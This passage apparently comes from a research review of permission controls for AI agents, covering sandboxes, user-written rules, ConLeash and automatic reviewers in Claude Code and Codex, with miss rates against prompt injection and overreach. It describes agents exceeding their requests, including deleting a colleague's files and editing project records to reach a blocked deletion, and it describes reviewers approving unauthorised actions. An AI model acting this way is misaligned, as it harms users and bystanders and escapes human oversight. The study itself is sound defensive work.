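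For files, the equivalent is making changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files, while letting the agent work as if they had taken effect. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the result. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Ordinary version control protects less because it leaves out files the user has told it to ignore, and because an agent can delete the folder that holds the history. Since nobody can undo a leak, YoloFS also prompts the user before a command reads sensitive files, such as keys for logging in to other computers.

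In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed pending, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. These tests can't show how carefully people would read the list of changes after months of harmless ones. Keeping the old files for a few weeks after the user accepts the changes would protect someone who has stopped reading the list.

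### When the safe setting blocks ordinary work

In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't suit the job. Some sandboxes stopped programs from building or running their tests, and others failed to protect the files that needed it. The researchers say repeated prompts to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off entirely. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the product's original default of prompting for everything "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that some developers responded by bypassing the checks.

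Microsoft met the same resistance when it began blocking macros. Many people used macros for legitimate work and found the new way of unblocking them awkward. According to The Stack, Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022 after feedback and resumed it later that month.

Most users can end up turning off a default that only occasionally annoys them if each override is permanent. Suppose a strict sandbox blocks something a user needs about once a week, and each time there is a 5% chance that she turns it off for good. After 44 working weeks, about 10% of users would still have it on. If a looser sandbox got in the way four times a year, with the same 5% chance each time, 81% would still have it on. Even if the strict sandbox stopped 95% of the harm while it was on and the looser one only 70%, by then the looser one would be preventing 57% of the harm across all users, compared with 10% for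 the strict one.

Overrides do less damage if they expire. An agent could run one command outside the sandbox and then restore the limit. Many practitioners already want something like this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, they described giving agents more freedom inside a defined workspace and requiring approval outside it, and some preferred to confine an agent to a particular file or folder.

Makers can also offer a safer bypass mode that skips the prompts but keeps the sandbox and still refuses forbidden actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that, among the agents it tested, those with a bypass mode drop the sandbox along with the prompts. If a user turns on that mode only to reduce interruptions, an agent that follows a hidden instruction can access everything she can.

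### Who chooses, and who can change it

An agent's maker chooses the default and has interests besides safety, since it also gains when the agent stops less often. Anthropic steers users towards auto mode in several places. In manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the first option listed for approving a plan also turns auto mode on. OpenAI leaves automatic review off in Codex until the user selects it. So two makers of similar products have recommended opposite settings to people who may assume that the default is the expert choice.

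Anthropic doesn't apply its default to organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their sessions start in manual mode. Makers also have a reason not to abuse users' trust, because Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them.

An enforced limit leaves the user no such choice. Microsoft now requires multifactor sign-in for everyone who uses Azure, its cloud service, and an employer can remove auto mode from its staff's copies of Claude Code. Other limits restrict the agent but not its user. The shop owner can turn off a sandbox, but the agent inside it shouldn't be able to, because an attacker may have caused the attempt. For the same reason, Claude Code ignores a setting in a project's own files that would start the session in bypass mode. Otherwise, anyone who shared a project could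 turn on bypass mode for everyone who opened it.

Michael and Roesner argue for letting users set more of these limits themselves. They imagine an agent that can send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate someone booking through a small specialist travel company, yet be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport online. Forced protection can also cost more than it saves, as Redmiles and colleagues calculated for mandatory two-factor authentication.

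But the user isn't always the one harmed. A developer working on a disposable copy of a project can reasonably let an agent delete anything in it. Boyd's contacts, however, never agreed to receive messages from his agent, and they had no setting that could stop it. A fixed limit on how many people an agent can message in an hour would have protected them with little inconvenience to him.

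## Rules set in advance and automatic review

Software can enforce a cap on messages by counting them, without knowing what the user wants. Deciding whether an agent should delete a file or buy travel insurance requires judgment, because the answer depends on the task. If the user judges badly when a prompt interrupts her, she could instead write rules in advance for whole types of action, or leave the decision to an automatic reviewer.

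### People who wrote their own rules

In August 2026, Ting Yan compared these approaches in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, all Americans who didn't work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 scripted actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had requested, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

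Some participants decided on every action. Others had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the remaining ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The rest set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran without a prompt.

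| | Decided on every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

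The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to the participant each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

People who wrote rules saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask". Those most opposed to an action may have marked it "never", which would leave them out of the 66.8% approval rate and make it look worse than it is. But this can't explain the overall result, which counts the actions their "never" rules stopped as blocked.

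Reading private information was the easiest category to settle in advance, since both actions in it were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never". If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, still slightly less than the people who had no rules. But they couldn't have known when they wrote the rules that "never" would block nothing useful, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible.

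Yan's data can't show why these participants approved so often when a prompt appeared. Having written rules may have made them feel protected already. They rated their control over the assistant about as highly as the other groups did.

Yan assigned only the early participants at random, then recruited more people just for the group that wrote rules, because it was smaller than the others. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The day was also a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with nobody's real money or messages at stake.

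People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Even excluding that call, people with rules approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people without rules.

Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", software should show them which actions would trigger a prompt. The software could also propose narrower rules based on what they do. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to her roommate could allow those and still get a prompt for messages to anyone new.

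### Reusing and predicting decisions

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research system that builds rules of this kind from the user's approvals. Suppose the shop owner's agent needs to search for a price list. An ordinary "always allow" would let it search anywhere on the computer from then on. ConLeash offers her narrower choices, such as allowing searches in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search her whole home folder, she gets a new prompt.

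ConLeash checks whether an earlier approval covers a new action. A language model labels what the action reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. Fixed rules then compare those labels with what the user has allowed. The user can also set absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers.

On 984 mostly synthetic action sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of permitted actions run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode detected six.

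That comparison favours ConLeash because it was built to detect such actions, while auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. The developers may have wanted many of the 291 actions. ConLeash would also have interrupted the developers for roughly one action in five, whereas auto mode blocked seven actions out of 1,435.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside ordinary permission prompts. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash's saved permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, and fifteen of the sixteen people preferred it. Unlike most of Yan's participants, they were willing to commit to rules, perhaps because each rule was narrow and came from an action they were being asked about. But when an action goes beyond a rule, ConLeash still relies on the user to read the prompt.

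Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by telling it which personal data it could share with which services. The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's remaining answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of similar people.

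The model was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always allowed sharing would have been right about 69% of the time, because that proportion of the answers were permissions to share. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program. It also wrongly granted about 15% of the requests that people would have refused permanently.

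Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only the requests it was most confident about, but those were 26% of the total. A user with 100 requests a day would still have to answer 74 herself, and the model would get one or two of the others wrong.

A prediction can also be accurate but bad for the user. When the assistant requested data it didn't need, participants who believed the data was necessary shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from these decisions will overshare too.

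Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 permission systems they surveyed. Twelve systems demanded little effort from users, eleven expressed permissions with formal precision, and twelve enforced them by fixed rules or the user's own decisions rather than an AI model's judgement. No system did all three. Prudentia came close but relied on the user to approve exceptions for every request. The five commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely see into or adjust.

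### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control. Actions covered by a narrow allow-rule skip review too, but broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, stop applying while auto mode is on because they would let the most dangerous commands run unreviewed. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

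A quick filter that leans towards blocking checks each of these actions. If the filter flags one, the model examines it again and reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees, Anthropic found that the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both steps together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second step also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases of overreach.

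When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. Each wrong block usually means only that the agent has to try again, so the reviewer can be more cautious than a user who has to deal with every false alarm herself. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to prompting the user, or ends the session if no one is there to answer.

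The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has opened. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and removes the files and pages because they could contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans the files and pages and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. Without this material, the reviewer may lack facts it needs, such as whose job the agent is canceling when the command gives only the job's number.

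On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release of Claude Code extended it to every plan.

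### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar cases could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also miss more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

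The evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. The rates of serious unrequested harm, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. These sessions aren't a random sample, and the systems may have flagged them for different reasons in each mode.

Anthropic's percentages, 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for automatic, could arise even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them involving serious harm, and the safety system flagged all the harmful ones. Suppose it also flagged 300 harmless manual sessions and 800 harmless automatic ones, perhaps because an agent that works alone for hours does more that looks unusual. Serious harm would then appear in 20 of 320 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 20 of 820 flagged automatic ones (2.4%).

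The real difference could also be larger than Anthropic's figures suggest. Checking this would require Anthropic to publish how many sessions of each kind it examined and how much harm occurred in the sessions its systems didn't flag. Users also chose their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that let Anthropic use their data.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the specific examples used to strengthen it. Apollo designed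 the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer misses danger in ordinary work.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for auto mode's reviewer, because the same models resisted almost every attack in bypass mode too, where the success rate was 0.09%.

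The Codex results are better evidence that outside checks help. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI updated its reviewer after the test.

That reviewer, Auto-review, checks fewer actions than Claude Code's because it sees only requests to go beyond the sandbox or use certain connected tools. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. After the seven refusals in their internal snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

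In synthetic tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. Including attempts to delete or tamper with data lowers the prompt injection figure to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the extra misses weren't serious. They also report that testers tricked Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

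### When the user hasn't said where to stop

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when they tested requests with unclear limits. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services or deleting old files. Each made the goal clear but left out an important detail, such as which files the agent could delete. Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

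Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checks edits to project files, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often edited the project's records to get the same result. Even among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic's 17% and this 81% are compatible because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which real users may make less often.

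In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went too far, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of those actions and 10% of the acceptable ones, so users could learn almost nothing from a block about whether the agent had overstepped.

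The researchers then examined the 143 actions that had gone too far. In 132 cases, the agent broke only rules that were missing from both the user's request and everything it had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it chose some that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer.

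Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating its limits, then had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| | Went too far but approved, original request | Went too far but approved, limits stated | Acceptable but blocked, original request | Acceptable but blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
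| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, though the drop in Codex's wrongful blocks could be due to chance. The agents improved even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action that exceeded them.

These sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user might forget the rule that turns out to matter. Yan's participants avoided firm rules for broad categories, but they had no particular job in mind when they chose. A rule like "Delete only my own files" may be easier to commit to because it concerns one job and doesn't block anything the user wants. An agent could also suggest the limit and have the user confirm it before the job starts.

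### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

A reviewer adds the most protection when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If an agent oversteps in 1% of its actions and an independent reviewer misses 17% of those cases, 0.17% of all actions are oversteps that get through. If both misread vague requests in the same way, the figure could stay close to 1%.

Using a different model doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, and under the original requests the models missed between 29% and 87% of the actions that went too far. Replacing the reviewer in Codex or Qwen Code with a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce misses. In Claude Code, a stronger reviewer reduced misses from ten of 24 to one, but only because it refused to complete the second check and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger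 reviewer wrongly blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions, compared with 23 for the original reviewer.

Giving the reviewer more to read greatly reduced misses when the limits were stated, but didn't reduce them overall when the limits were unstated. In the researchers' common test, reviewers missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations when they saw only the job's number, and 4% when they could also read the earlier output that showed whose job it was. Anthropic's decision to hide this output can therefore increase misses. However, Anthropic hides it to guard against hidden instructions aimed at the reviewer, and the tests contained none.

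A reviewer can also notice that the user hasn't authorised an action and approve it anyway. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. The people affected, such as a colleague who loses files, might consider the effects more serious.

### Less insight and less control

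Users can find it hard to tell that an automatic reviewer made a decision, let alone why it allowed an action. Michael and Roesner concluded that such a reviewer had allowed the Claude chatbot to create the email draft without asking. They could prevent these approvals only by blocking the tool or disconnecting it.

Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents can read the reviewer's rules, but this doesn't let them predict each decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer's policy is public and that users can edit it, and Claude Code can list its default rules on request. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

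Automatic review also shifts some control from the user to the tool's maker. Codex users can override a refusal for one specific action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This protects her from approving a leak by reflex, but inconveniences her when she has a good reason to share the material.

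People seem to want the final say when the stakes are high. Of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study, 14 said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. All 16 said they would follow ConLeash if it asked for their approval of an action that auto mode had classified as safe. But they were answering a hypothetical question from ConLeash's developers, and the more cautious answer had no downside for them.

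### Trusting the reviewer out of habit

A user who has stopped reading prompts may also stop checking the automatic reviewer. After seeing the agent work for weeks without trouble, she learns that she can leave it alone. Willison quotes Anthropic staff saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. They may have good reasons, but wide use doesn't show whether people still check the agent's work.

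No study here follows users long enough to measure this. In Yan's experiment, people with an automatic reviewer approved 46% of overreach, compared with 40% among those who decided on everything. Excessive trust or chance could explain the difference.

Users can also respond to better protection by taking more risk. In Anthropic's tester study, 86% of dangerous commands got past people and 11% got past the reviewer. If users gave their agents enough extra work and access to produce eight times as many dangerous commands, about the same number would get through as before. People who switch from bypass mode have less room to increase the danger, since they were already letting the agent do everything.

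Makers can reply that inattention does less damage when there is an automatic reviewer, because a working reviewer still protects a user who ignores it, whereas a user who approves every prompt by reflex stops nothing. This reply is strong for the agent's ordinary mistakes. It is weaker for requests with unstated limits, where the reviewer often fails and only the user knows what she meant.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but someone who has left everything to the automatic reviewer for months may not notice one. Anthropic lets users have auto mode stop for their approval at chosen points, for example before the agent sends code to a shared repository. The shop owner could require her own approval before the agent changes the live shop and leave the test runs to the reviewer.
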